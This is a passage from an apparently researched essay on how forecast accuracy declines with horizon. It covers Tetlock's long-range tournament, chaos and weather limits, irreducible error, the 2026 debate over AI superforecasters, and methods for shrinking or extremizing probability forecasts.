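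The aggregator was the most accurate method at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts have distinct, useful knowledge about the next decade, so their disagreements are informative. At 25 years the disagreements may be mostly noise, which averaging cancels out. The difference was small, and the aggregator was given the true base rates, so its advantage at the shorter horizons comes partly from hindsight.

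### Projecting the scores to 50 and 100 years

To guess what happens beyond 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues fitted a log-logistic curve to the scores:

Brier score at t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

The error is 0 when t is 0 and rises toward 1. The parameter α is the horizon at which the error reaches 0.5, and β controls the shape of the rise. On the fitted curves, the error of border forecasters reaches 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time, just after 50 years. Proliferation forecasters, expert or not, still have a lower error than that at 100 years.

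The log-logistic curve's ceiling of 1 is a problem because a forecaster only scores 1 by being certain and wrong every time. Someone who realises that they know nothing about the individual cases can state the base rate and expect 0.25 at worst, but the curve eventually passes 0.25 whatever data it is fitted to. A curve that goes through 0.15 at 25 years and 0.25 just after 50 reaches about 0.36 at 100 years, which would mean that forecasters do much worse than if they said 50% every time.

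A forecaster who used the base rate would do better than that. If borders kept changing at the pace of the first 25 years, 41% would have changed after 50 years and 65% after 100, and the base rate would score 0.24 and 0.23. The curve's 50-year figure is still a plausible guess at when forecasters would stop beating the base rate on borders, because the base rate would score about 0.25 by then. But the estimate rests on scores at only three horizons.

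The proliferation projection is even weaker evidence of skill, because it is easy to do better than a constant 50% forecast when events are rare. Always forecasting 0% does better until a quarter of the events have happened. At the pace of the first 25 years, only about 23% of the proliferation cases would have happened after 50 years.

### How sceptics and meliorists read the results

Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. Sceptics believe small accidents send history off course so quickly that long-range forecasting is futile. Meliorists believe some things stay predictable for decades and that forecasters can find out which.

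Meliorists can point to the proliferation experts, who beat both the generalists and the base rate after spending about a minute on each country. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, the experts' lead grew slightly. The lead shrank a little but persisted when they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired nuclear weapons.

Sceptics reply that the questions were easy and the period was calm. Any newspaper reader in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil, and experts who get the easy cases right look skilled. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the experts also did better on the three countries that went nuclear. That test is weak, because anyone who gives high probabilities to everything will do well on events that happened. A better test adds countries that were under suspicion but never declared a weapon, such as Iran, Iraq,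 Syria and Libya, and the experts did better on that test too.

The forecasts of nuclear war show how much forecasters' scores can depend on a single event. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave it an average chance of 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, and the non-experts gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance within 100 years, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group did better up to 2022 doesn't help anyone choose between their forecasts for 2097.

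Sceptics and meliorists can both explain away almost any result, so Tetlock and colleagues want them to commit to predictions in advance. A sceptic might predict that expertise has no effect beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and a meliorist might predict an effect of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The effect for proliferation was 0.4, which would shock the sceptic but only mildly surprise the meliorist.

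### What older forecasts can add

People were publishing long-range forecasts well before 1988, but Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much of value from them. He wrote *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One 1964 forecast was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them no longer exist or are inconsistent. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so no one can tell how confident they were in the forecasts that turned out wrong. There is usually no baseline to show how hard the questions were, and often no sign that anyone planned to check the answers.

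Muehlhauser also re-examined the claim that experts' accuracy falls to chance about five years out. The figures from Tetlock's 2005 book, which Open Philanthropy reproduces in its notes to the review, show a smaller drop. Experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% at longer horizons, mostly three to five years. Non-experts' forecasts explained about 14% and 13%.

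Muehlhauser commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) to fill the gap. Mullins's team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the UN's climate panel. They could check 435 of the forecasts and analysed 423. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years.

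About a third succeeded at every horizon, and Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the 30% rule allows a larger miss for a longer forecast. A 25-year forecast could be seven and a half years out in either direction. Mullins's appendix gives the chance that a random guess would succeed, and it rises steeply:

| Forecast horizon | Successes | Success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
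|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 124 | 34% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 94 of 252 | 37% | 23–38% |

Forecasters did almost three times as well as guessing at 10 years. At 30 years, they succeeded 37% of the time, which is hardly better than the 32% expected from guessing. Their skill was therefore lower at the longer range, even though their success rate was steady.

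The random-guess figures are rough, since they assume that an event is equally likely in any of 59 years, and Muehlhauser doesn't find that model convincing. He also found forecasts that the study had misjudged. One from 1975 correctly described the antennas that space-communication stations would have in 1985, but the study counted it as a failure because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

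Mullins also reports that every forecasting method beat guessing, but the test doesn't show this. It checked whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method with few forecasts can be worse and still pass. Forecasts made by asking experts succeeded 17% of the time, against 21% for guessing. All but one of these expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

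Extending a measured trend did best among the methods with a reasonable number of cases, at 49%. Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be early as late, but could measure this only for the 236 events that eventually happened. The comparison therefore leaves out forecasts of events that never happened, which were too optimistic.

An earlier study by the same group, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), did find that accuracy fell with the forecast horizon. It tested nine possible influences and found that only the method and the horizon mattered. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the data did not show why.

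Success rates also depend on who judges the forecasts and how they score them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists rated fewer than half of them good and timely. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book against its dates and passed 12. According to *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, experts who assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology for 2020 gave them an average accuracy of 0.76. Those experts gave credit for partly correct statements, so their figure can't be compared with Mullins's one in three.

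## Why predictability runs out

How fast a forecast loses its value depends on how its subject changes over time. Weather forecasters lose most of their skill within two weeks, while the errors of Tetlock's proliferation experts were still half as large as the base rate's after 25 years. Four patterns of change explain much of the difference, and they imply different long-range forecasts.

### Mean reversion

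Some quantities return to an average after a shock. If a share φ of any deviation from the average survives each year, the best forecast for h years ahead is

forecast = average + φ^h × (today's value − average)

Suppose a country's economy usually grows by 2% a year but grew by 7% this year, and φ is 0.8.

| Forecast horizon | Share of the deviation left | Growth forecast | Skill score against always forecasting 2% |
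|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 6.0% | 0.64 |
| 5 years | 33% | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| 10 years | 11% | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| 25 years | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.00 |

The skill score is φ^(2h), the square of the share of the boom that survives, so it falls faster than that share. After five years the forecast still includes a third of the boom, but knowing about the boom reduces the squared error by only a tenth. At ten years the long-run average is almost as good as the best possible forecast.

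The result depends heavily on φ. If φ is 0.95, 60% of the deviation remains after ten years, and a few decades of data may not be enough to tell 0.95 from 0.8.

### Random walks with drift

Other quantities have no average to return to. In a random walk with drift, each year adds a fixed amount d and a random shock whose effect never fades. The best forecast for h years ahead is today's value plus d × h. The variances of independent shocks add up, so if each year's shock has a standard deviation of σ, the forecast error has a standard deviation of σ√h.

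Suppose an index rises by 2 points a year on average, and the standard deviation of its yearly changes is 3 points. The forecast for next year is a rise of 2 points, give or take 3. For 25 years ahead, it is a rise of 50, give or take 15. The forecast should follow the trend, with a band that widens with the horizon. Moving it toward the index's historical average would be a mistake, because that average lies far below today's value and nothing pulls the index back to it.

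The band is wider when the forecaster has to estimate d from past data. With n years of data, the standard deviation becomes σ√(h + h²/n). The second term comes from error in the estimated trend, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to the horizon and adds as much variance as the shocks when h equals n. For example, the chance that the index will be at least 30 points higher in 25 years is 91% if d is known exactly, but 76% if it is estimated from ten years of data. The chance that the index will be that much higher in ten years rises from 15% to 23%. A short record should therefore make forecasters less sure both that a trend will reach a given level by a given date and that it won't.

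### Chaotic error growth

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until two forecasts are no more alike than two randomly chosen days. If errors double every T days, a forecast stays useful for about

T × log₂(E_max / E_0) days

where E_0 is the error in the initial measurements and E_max is the error of a random guess. If T is 5 days and the initial error is one eighth of the maximum, the forecast lasts for three doublings, or 15 days. Halving the initial error adds only 5 more days.

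The two-week limit on weather forecasts came from a calculation of this sort. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and they extrapolated to a limit of about two weeks. Other estimates from the 1960s reached three weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* describes the limit as an empirical regularity, like Moore's law, that physics does not require. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who made chaos famous, wrote that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but does not establish how fast (Lorenz 1975).

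Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, had raised the possibility of a stricter limit that better measurements could not remove. Errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to the larger scales. Each improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error adds 4 days, the next adds 2, the next adds 1, and so on, the total gain can never exceed 8 days. Lorenz proposed that observers could not distinguish such a system from a random one, even though its equations contain no randomness.

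In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues used the main European forecasting model to test how far ahead weather can be predicted. Useful forecasts extended to about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. They then ran the model from starting conditions that differed by only a tenth of today's measurement uncertainty. After 15 days, the forecasts were almost as different as random days from the same season. During one severe winter cold spell in northern Europe, one run predicted slightly warm weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States. They estimate that a tenfold improvement in measurements would extend useful forecasts by at most five days.

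Machine-learning weather models have reopened the question of whether forecasts have a two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared them with what actually happened, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to shrink the error. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. When they tuned a smaller set of forecasts over 32 days, some skill lasted to day 33. If small-scale errors imposed a two-week limit, no starting conditions should produce forecasts this good, so Vonich and Hakim suggest that those errors may only weakly affect large weather systems.

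However, Vonich and Hakim found the starting conditions by using the weather they were trying to forecast, which no one can do in real time. Some of their adjustments to those conditions also compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When they put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learning model, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give another reason for caution. They found that models like these lack the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz described, and traced this to training data that leave out fast, small-scale weather. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days, but small errors grew in the 1-hour version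 much as they do in physics-based models. The 1-hour version may lose range partly because its output is fed back into it 24 times for each day of the forecast. The team found the same trade-off in a simple artificial system, where networks trained on every variable predicted the large-scale ones about seven times worse than networks trained on only the large-scale ones at longer intervals.

A model that learns only the average effect of small-scale weather can forecast better than one that simulates it in detail. GraphCast can't be used to settle whether the real atmosphere has a two-week limit on predictability, because the model lacks the process that is supposed to cause that limit.

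Whatever the exact limit, the right forecast beyond it is the usual weather for that place and season. A forecaster asked in January for the chance of rain on a particular day in July should give the share of July days with rain. Some slower features, such as the El Niño warming of the Pacific, stay predictable for more than a month and can justify a small departure from that base rate.

### Structural breaks and positive feedback

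Weather forecast errors stop growing because the climate keeps temperatures and winds within a familiar range. Other systems can leave their past range permanently. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, such as a new constitution or technology, after which the old average no longer applies.

Suppose an event has happened in 2% of past years, and each year brings a 5% chance of a break that permanently raises the rate to 10%. The chance that the old rate still applies after h years is 0.95^h, which is 60% after ten years and 28% after 25. The forecast for the 25th year should be 0.28 × 2% + 0.72 × 10%, or about 8%, four times the historical rate. Forecasters seldom know the chance of a break or what will follow it, so they need a base rate for breaks as well as for events. They often have to estimate the rate of breaks from a broader reference class,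 for example by counting how often other countries' constitutions have collapsed.

Positive feedback means that growth causes more growth, which corresponds to a φ above 1 in the mean-reversion formula. With φ at 1.2, a deviation is 2.5 times as large after five years and 6.2 times as large after ten, so the historical average becomes a worse forecast every year. Small errors in the growth rate also compound. If something grows by 25% a year and a forecaster assumes 20%, the forecast will be a third too low after ten years and nearly two thirds too low after 25.

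When the growth rate is steady, taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, and the random walk with drift applies to the logarithm. If growth itself raises the growth rate, even a forecast from that line will be too low. Feedback also runs into limits eventually, such as the size of a market, and early data rarely show when.

Feedback or a break may make the usual methods fail for AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, even though they do well on most other subjects. Some experts he consulted disagree that there is a problem.

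### Error that no one can remove

Zhang and colleagues distinguish practical predictability, which better models and measurements can extend, from intrinsic predictability, which is fixed. The same distinction applies to probability forecasts. Suppose the best use of all available information would give an event a 70% chance. A forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so better forecasting could reduce the expected score by only 0.04.

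In practice no one can observe the 70%. The best score so far is only an upper bound on the irreducible error. If many different methods stop improving at about the same score, they may have reached the irreducible error, or they may all lack the same information.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues reported in 2020, was a test of this kind. It used a long-running study that had followed several thousand American children from birth and collected nearly 13,000 variables about their families by the time they were nine. The organisers gave researchers these data, along with outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and asked them to predict the outcomes for the rest. The six outcomes included school grades, hardship at home and eviction. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams submitted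 predictions, using methods that ranged from models based on social theory to ones that started from a large number of variables.

Measured against always predicting the average, the best predictions had skill scores of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. For layoffs, which affected 21% of families in the training data, a skill score of 0.05 means a Brier score of 0.158 instead of 0.166. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables, mostly facts about the mother and an earlier measure of the outcome.

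The agreement among 160 teams suggests that they had extracted most of what those data contained about these outcomes, but it is weaker evidence about what other data might contain. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families to find out why their lives had been hard to predict, and concluded that the causes may apply well beyond one study. However, *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models could predict people's cognitive ability and education from essays about as well as genetic data or expert assessments could, or better. This result shows that a new kind of data can reveal information that standard surveys miss. It doesn't overturn the Fragile Families finding, because the people were all born in Britain in 1958 and education may be easier to predict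 than a layoff.

### The 2026 argument about the ceiling

AI forecasters have made the size of the irreducible error a practical question. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this prediction a good test of their wider view that AI will rarely far surpass people. Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about forecasting but expects AI to become vastly better than people at most other things.

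Reeves's evidence comes from *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared betting markets with very simple models on over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. The Las Vegas market predicted football games' final margins 3% more accurately than a model that used only the home team's usual advantage and the two teams' recent records. A market predicted films' opening-weekend revenue 6% more accurately than a model based on the number of screens and web searches.

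A simple model can nearly match a market either because the outcome is mostly unpredictable or because a few facts predict it well. In football, converting the paper's error figures to Brier scores gives about 0.21 for the market, 0.22 for the simple model and 0.24 for always giving the home team a 58% chance. No method removed much error, so the games were mostly unpredictable with the information available. In films, the market's skill score against predicting average revenue was about 0.88 and the simple model's was 0.87. Revenue was highly predictable, and a model using only two facts predicted it nearly as well as the market did.

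In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander objects that sports are a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues had checked for this by repeating the football comparison for games between winning and losing teams, and the market's advantage was still small. Alexander isn't convinced, because Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets beat it by 0.04.

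That comparison exaggerates the professionals' skill if most of their questions resolved "no". If 29% resolved "yes", the rate mentioned earlier for Metaculus in 2019, forecasting 29% every time would beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.044. About two thirds of the gap would remain, so geopolitical questions still seem to leave more room for skill than football.

To estimate how much forecasting can still improve, Alexander uses a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He makes three guesses about the score at which AI will stop improving. If it improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56. If it improves on them by as much as the elite forecasting team Samotsvety improved on ordinary professionals, it reaches 65. If people are as far from perfect forecasting as grandmasters are from perfect chess,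 it reaches 85. For an event that is going to happen and that a market prices at 50%, these AI systems would give average probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%, respectively.

As Alexander says, the estimates rest on rough conversions. They also assume that future gains will resemble past ones. Chess is the least convincing comparison because nothing in the game is random or hidden, so perfect play has no irreducible error. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

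In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves replies that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to forecast slightly better than the best people over the next couple of years, but allows that a true superintelligence might do more. His position is closer to Alexander's than it sounds, because an AI that turned 50% into 54% would fit both Reeves's "slightly" and Alexander's lowest estimate.

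Alexander suggests that "Will AI take most human jobs by 2050?" may involve almost no chance, because someone who fully understood AI and economics could work out the answer. But the answer also depends on laws that no one has yet written and on when any slowdown in AI progress begins. In a system with strong feedback, small differences in either could shift the date by years. The sports and film forecasts looked only days ahead, and the Metaculus contest covered a few months at most, so they can't show how much chance matters over decades.

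## How much to shrink a forecast at each horizon

Listeners rarely know how much of the confidence in an 80% forecast for ten years ahead is justified. But if the forecaster has a track record, listeners can compare earlier forecasts with what happened to estimate w(h), the fraction of a forecast's distance from the base rate worth keeping at horizon h.

### Shrinking a quantity

The calculation is simplest for a quantity such as a temperature. Suppose July in some city averages 20°C and a forecaster predicts 24°C for next July. The 4-degree deviation is partly signal, meaning conditions that really will make July warm, and partly error. The best estimate is

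estimate = average + w × (forecast − average)

where

w = variance of the signal ÷ (variance of the signal + variance of the error)

If past forecasts show a signal variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, w is 0.25 and the best estimate is 21°C.

The formula for w minimises the expected squared error, V − 2wC + w²F, where V is the variance of the outcomes, F is the variance of the forecasts, and C is their covariance. The error is smallest when w = C/F. If a forecast's deviation is signal plus independent error, C is the variance of the signal, and F is the variance of the signal plus the variance of the error. For yes-or-no events, C/F is the "share to keep" calculated earlier for Tetlock's forecasters.

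The signal's share, w, usually falls as the horizon grows. When the forecast is today's value of a mean-reverting quantity, w is φ^h. Meteorologists have long used damped forecasts of this kind. Niraula et al. (2021) describe two benchmarks, persistence (present conditions will last) and climatology (the usual conditions will return). Persistence is more accurate at short horizons and climatology at longer ones. A damped forecast starts close to persistence and moves toward climatology as the horizon grows.

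Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, combined persistence, climatology and the recent monthly trend to predict El Niño. They intended it as a "no-skill" baseline, so a more sophisticated model would have to beat a forecast already shrunk by the best available amount.

### Shrinking a probability

Probabilities are easier to shrink on the log-odds scale, because evidence adds up there. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of an event. Someone who moves from a base rate of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) is claiming evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 36. The shrinkage formula keeps a share w(h) of that evidence:

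logit p* = logit b + w(h) × (logit p − logit b)

where p is the forecast, b is the base rate, p* is the shrunk forecast, and logit p is the log-odds of p. A weight of 1 leaves the forecast alone and a weight of 0 replaces it with the base rate.

Suppose the company with the most widely used AI system loses its lead in one year out of ten, and an analyst gives an 80% chance that this will happen in a particular year that begins h years from now. In the table, w halves every five years, so w(h) = 2^(−h/5). The five-year half-life is illustrative and does not come from data.

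| Years until the window opens | Weight w | Evidence multiplies the odds by | Shrunk forecast | Expected Brier cost of leaving it at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 23 | 72% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 21% | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 12% | 0.46 |

The last column uses the fact that if the true chance is q, stating p instead adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. At ten years, if the true chance is 21%, stating 80% adds 0.34. The expected score is then 0.17 for the shrunk forecast and 0.51 for the original, about twice the 0.25 for saying 50%.

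If the analyst's 80% was right and a listener shrinks it to 21%, the listener loses the same 0.34. A weight that is much too low therefore does as much damage as one that is much too high.

The base rate stays at 10% in this example because the window is always one year long. A forecast that something will happen *within* ten years needs a ten-year base rate, which is 65% if the yearly chance is 10%. With the same weight of 0.25 on the forecast, an 80% forecast falls only to 69%, and a sceptic's 20% forecast rises to 54%.

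### Why the weight might fall exponentially

One argument for a constant half-life comes from *Kairosis*, in which Hassoun, Powell and MacKay study how to combine forecasts made at different times about the same question. They reason that if events that invalidate earlier forecasts occur independently and at a constant rate, old forecasts should be discounted exponentially. A five-year half-life corresponds to one such event about every seven years.

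One method for combining forecasts looks for signs of when events happened. For example, forecasters were unusually active in early August 2017 on a Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would be US president in 2019, and their forecasts shifted. Someone using this method to combine the forecasts on 10 October 2017 would give those from before the shift weights below 0.25 and later ones weights between 0.8 and 1.

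A forecast made today may stay informative for years and then lose most of its predictive value in a week. No one knows in advance when this will happen, so a smooth w(h) is an average over the possible dates. If AI research speeds up, events that invalidate forecasts may come more often, and w(h) would fall faster than past records suggest.

### Log-odds shrinkage and the linear mix

A simpler rule mixes the probabilities directly:

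p* = w × p + (1 − w) × b

This rule is right if the forecast is still fully valid with probability w and otherwise contains no information. It fits the staleness argument, in which a single event can make a forecast worthless. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar reason for averaging several experts' probabilities when one expert has all the available information, the others add nothing, and no one can tell which expert is the informed one.

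Log-odds shrinkage suits a forecaster who has real evidence but consistently overstates its strength. The table compares the rules for a base rate of 10% and a weight of 0.25.

| Original forecast | Linear mix | Log-odds shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 6% |
| 80% | 28% | 21% |
| 99% | 32% | 38% |
| 99.99% | 32% | 66% |

For the 80% forecast, the two rules differ by at most about seven points at any horizon, which is small compared with the uncertainty about w. They differ more for extreme forecasts. With these numbers, the linear mix stays between 7.5% and 32.5%, however confident the forecaster is. Log-odds shrinkage has no such limits, and it leaves a forecast of 100% at 100% whatever the weight.

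Log-odds shrinkage therefore needs a cap on extreme forecasts. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from IARPA's geopolitical tournament. On each of their 166 questions, at least one person answered 0% and at least one answered 100%. They replaced these answers with 1% and 99%, and report that the exact cap made little difference to their results. A cap matters more for a listener who has only one forecast. In the table, it would reduce the last forecast from 66% to 38%.

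### Estimating the weight from past forecasts

Estimating w(h) takes a set of resolved forecasts, each with its forecast horizon and a base rate that someone could have known at the time. After sorting the forecasts into horizon bands, such as under one year, one to three years and three to ten, an analyst fits a logistic regression in each band:

log-odds of the event = logit b + a + w × (logit p − logit b)

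The slope w is the weight for that band. The intercept a shows whether the base rates were too high or too low. If a is negative, events happened less often than the reference classes implied, even after allowing for the forecasts.

Le's regression on market prices, described earlier, is the same equation without the base rates. When one base rate applies to every question, the two equations give the same slope, and the base rate appears in Le's intercept as (1 − w) × logit b. Using the slope without the intercept shrinks forecasts toward 50%. With a weight of 0.5 and a base rate of 10%, an 80% forecast should become 40%, but the slope alone would give 67%. A single base rate may also be too crude, since 24% of weather contracts on Kalshi resolved "yes", compared with 41% of sports contracts.

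This kind of regression assumes that the correction is a straight line on the log-odds scale. To check this, Le also fitted calibration curves that assume only that events become more likely as their price rises. The results agreed with the straight-line ones. At a price of 75 cents, political events happened about 89% of the time and weather events about 69%, so the same price needs to be corrected upward for politics and downward for weather.

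#### Small samples

Slopes are hard to measure. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 100 unrelated questions, saying 30% for half of them and 5% for the other half, the true slope is 1, but the standard error of the estimate is about 0.34, so a result anywhere between 0.3 and 1.7 would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,200 questions. There are far too few resolved ten-year forecasts about AI with stated probabilities to do that.

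#### Correlated questions

Related questions make the problem worse. Ten questions about whether AI systems will pass different benchmarks by 2030 may all depend on the same chip shortage. If 100 questions come in groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they contain roughly as much information as 18 unrelated questions. In Le's data, many trades concern the same event. Accounting for this made the standard errors about 50 times as large as they were when every trade was treated as independent, so 2,500 trades contained about as much information as one independent trade.

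#### Borrowing and pooling slopes

Combining questions from different subjects increases the sample but can produce a slope that describes none of those subjects. Between one and three hours before closing, political contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 0.93, which looks almost calibrated. Le found that this was an average of very different groups. Contracts on the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81, and a small group about the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that events with higher prices happened slightly less often.

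Borrowing a slope from another subject is also risky. Le's model predicted a missing slope well when it was fitted to other slopes from the same subject, but poorly when it was fitted only to slopes from other subjects. A weight fitted to geopolitical questions may therefore work poorly for AI questions.

Le also uses partial pooling, a compromise between trusting each slope and averaging them all, which shrinks the noisy slopes toward the overall pattern. Pooling reduced the slope for politics from 0.156 above the average across subjects to 0.107 above it.

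Horizon bands can share information in a similar way if the analyst fits one curve, such as w(h) = 2^(−h/H), to all of them. For example, slopes of 0.90 at one year and 0.60 at five both fit a half-life H of about 6.7 years. The curve then gives a weight of 0.36 at ten years without any ten-year data. Because that figure depends entirely on the assumed shape, it should come with a wide margin of error.

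### The objection that good forecasters have already shrunk

A forecaster who knows about base rates will have allowed for them before stating a number. If the forecaster who predicted 24°C for July had already damped the prediction, the stated forecast would have been 21°C. A listener who damps it again by the same factor gets 20.25°C and loses three quarters of the useful signal.

The objection is correct for any calibrated forecaster. A listener who knows only the base rate and a calibrated forecast of 70% can't improve on 70%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) builds its models around the condition that someone who hears from a single calibrated expert should adopt that expert's forecast unchanged, and credits the condition to work by Dawid and others in 1995. The regression gives the same answer, since a calibrated forecaster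 has a slope of 1.

Tetlock's long-range data show that shrinking a forecast a second time could erase an expert's advantage over the base rate. The nuclear proliferation experts had a Brier score of 0.05 at 25 years, and the best correction in hindsight would have kept 85% of each forecast's distance from the average. Halving that distance every five years would have kept only 3% and worsened their score to about 0.10, the same as the base rate's. At ten years, the same experts' forecasts needed no shrinkage.

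A half-life that suits one forecaster can be badly wrong for another, because the right weight on a forecast depends on how much the forecaster overstates their evidence, not on how little evidence they have. A calibrated forecaster's skill can decline with the horizon while the weight stays at 1, because their forecasts already move closer to the base rate. A forecaster who is as bold about events ten years away as about next month, but less skilled at predicting them, needs a weight that falls with the horizon.

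Calibration can also hide problems at particular horizons. A forecaster who is too timid about next month and too bold about the next decade may look calibrated when all the forecasts are pooled. If most of them are short-range, the record will contain little evidence about the long-range ones. The regression therefore needs a separate slope for each horizon band.

A listener can sometimes check for overconfidence before any outcomes are known. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts equals b(1 − b) times the skill score, where b is the base rate and the skill score is the share of the base rate's error that the forecasts remove. With a base rate of 10% and a skill score of 0.1, the variance is 0.009, so the forecaster can give an 80% chance to no more than about one question in 55. Someone who says 80% on one question in ten is implicitly claiming a skill score above 0.5.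 If no one has shown that much skill at a ten-year horizon, the forecasts are probably too bold.

When there is no record and no way to check the spread, the listener has to guess how much to shrink the forecast. If the analyst in the earlier example is equally likely to be calibrated or to need a weight of 0.25, the best ten-year forecast is the average of 80% and 21%, or about 51%. Better evidence about the analyst would move it toward 80% or 21%.

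The advice to adopt a calibrated forecast unchanged also assumes that the listener knows nothing the forecaster doesn't. A listener who has found a relevant reference class that the forecaster never considered may be right to move the forecast because of that new information, even though the forecast needs no correction for overconfidence.

### Averages that are too timid

Published long-range forecasts are often averages of many people's answers. Individual forecasts tend to be too extreme, but averages tend to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* attributes this partly to the probability scale ending at 0% and 100%, so that random errors near the ends push an average toward 50%. If three people mean to say 95% but one says 72% and another says 99%, the average is 89%, though the median is still 95%.

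The other explanation affects medians too. Each forecaster holds back because they know only part of the relevant information, but the group knows more than any of its members. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Each sees the coin land heads once and correctly says 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is 4/5. If they saw the same flip, the answer remains 2/3. Both forecasts are 2/3 in either case, so it is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone how much to extremize.

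#### How much extremizing helps

The simplest method averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a constant above 1. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested a one-parameter model of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. It was more accurate than several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

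The 166-question study by Satopää, Jensen and colleagues covered 2,365 people over the tournament's first two years and grouped them by how expert they said they were on each question. All five groups were collectively too timid, and the least expert group was the most timid. The researchers estimated a correction from nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every question had been used for testing.

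| How long the question stayed open | Brier score without the correction | Brier score with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or fewer | 0.064 | 0.055 |
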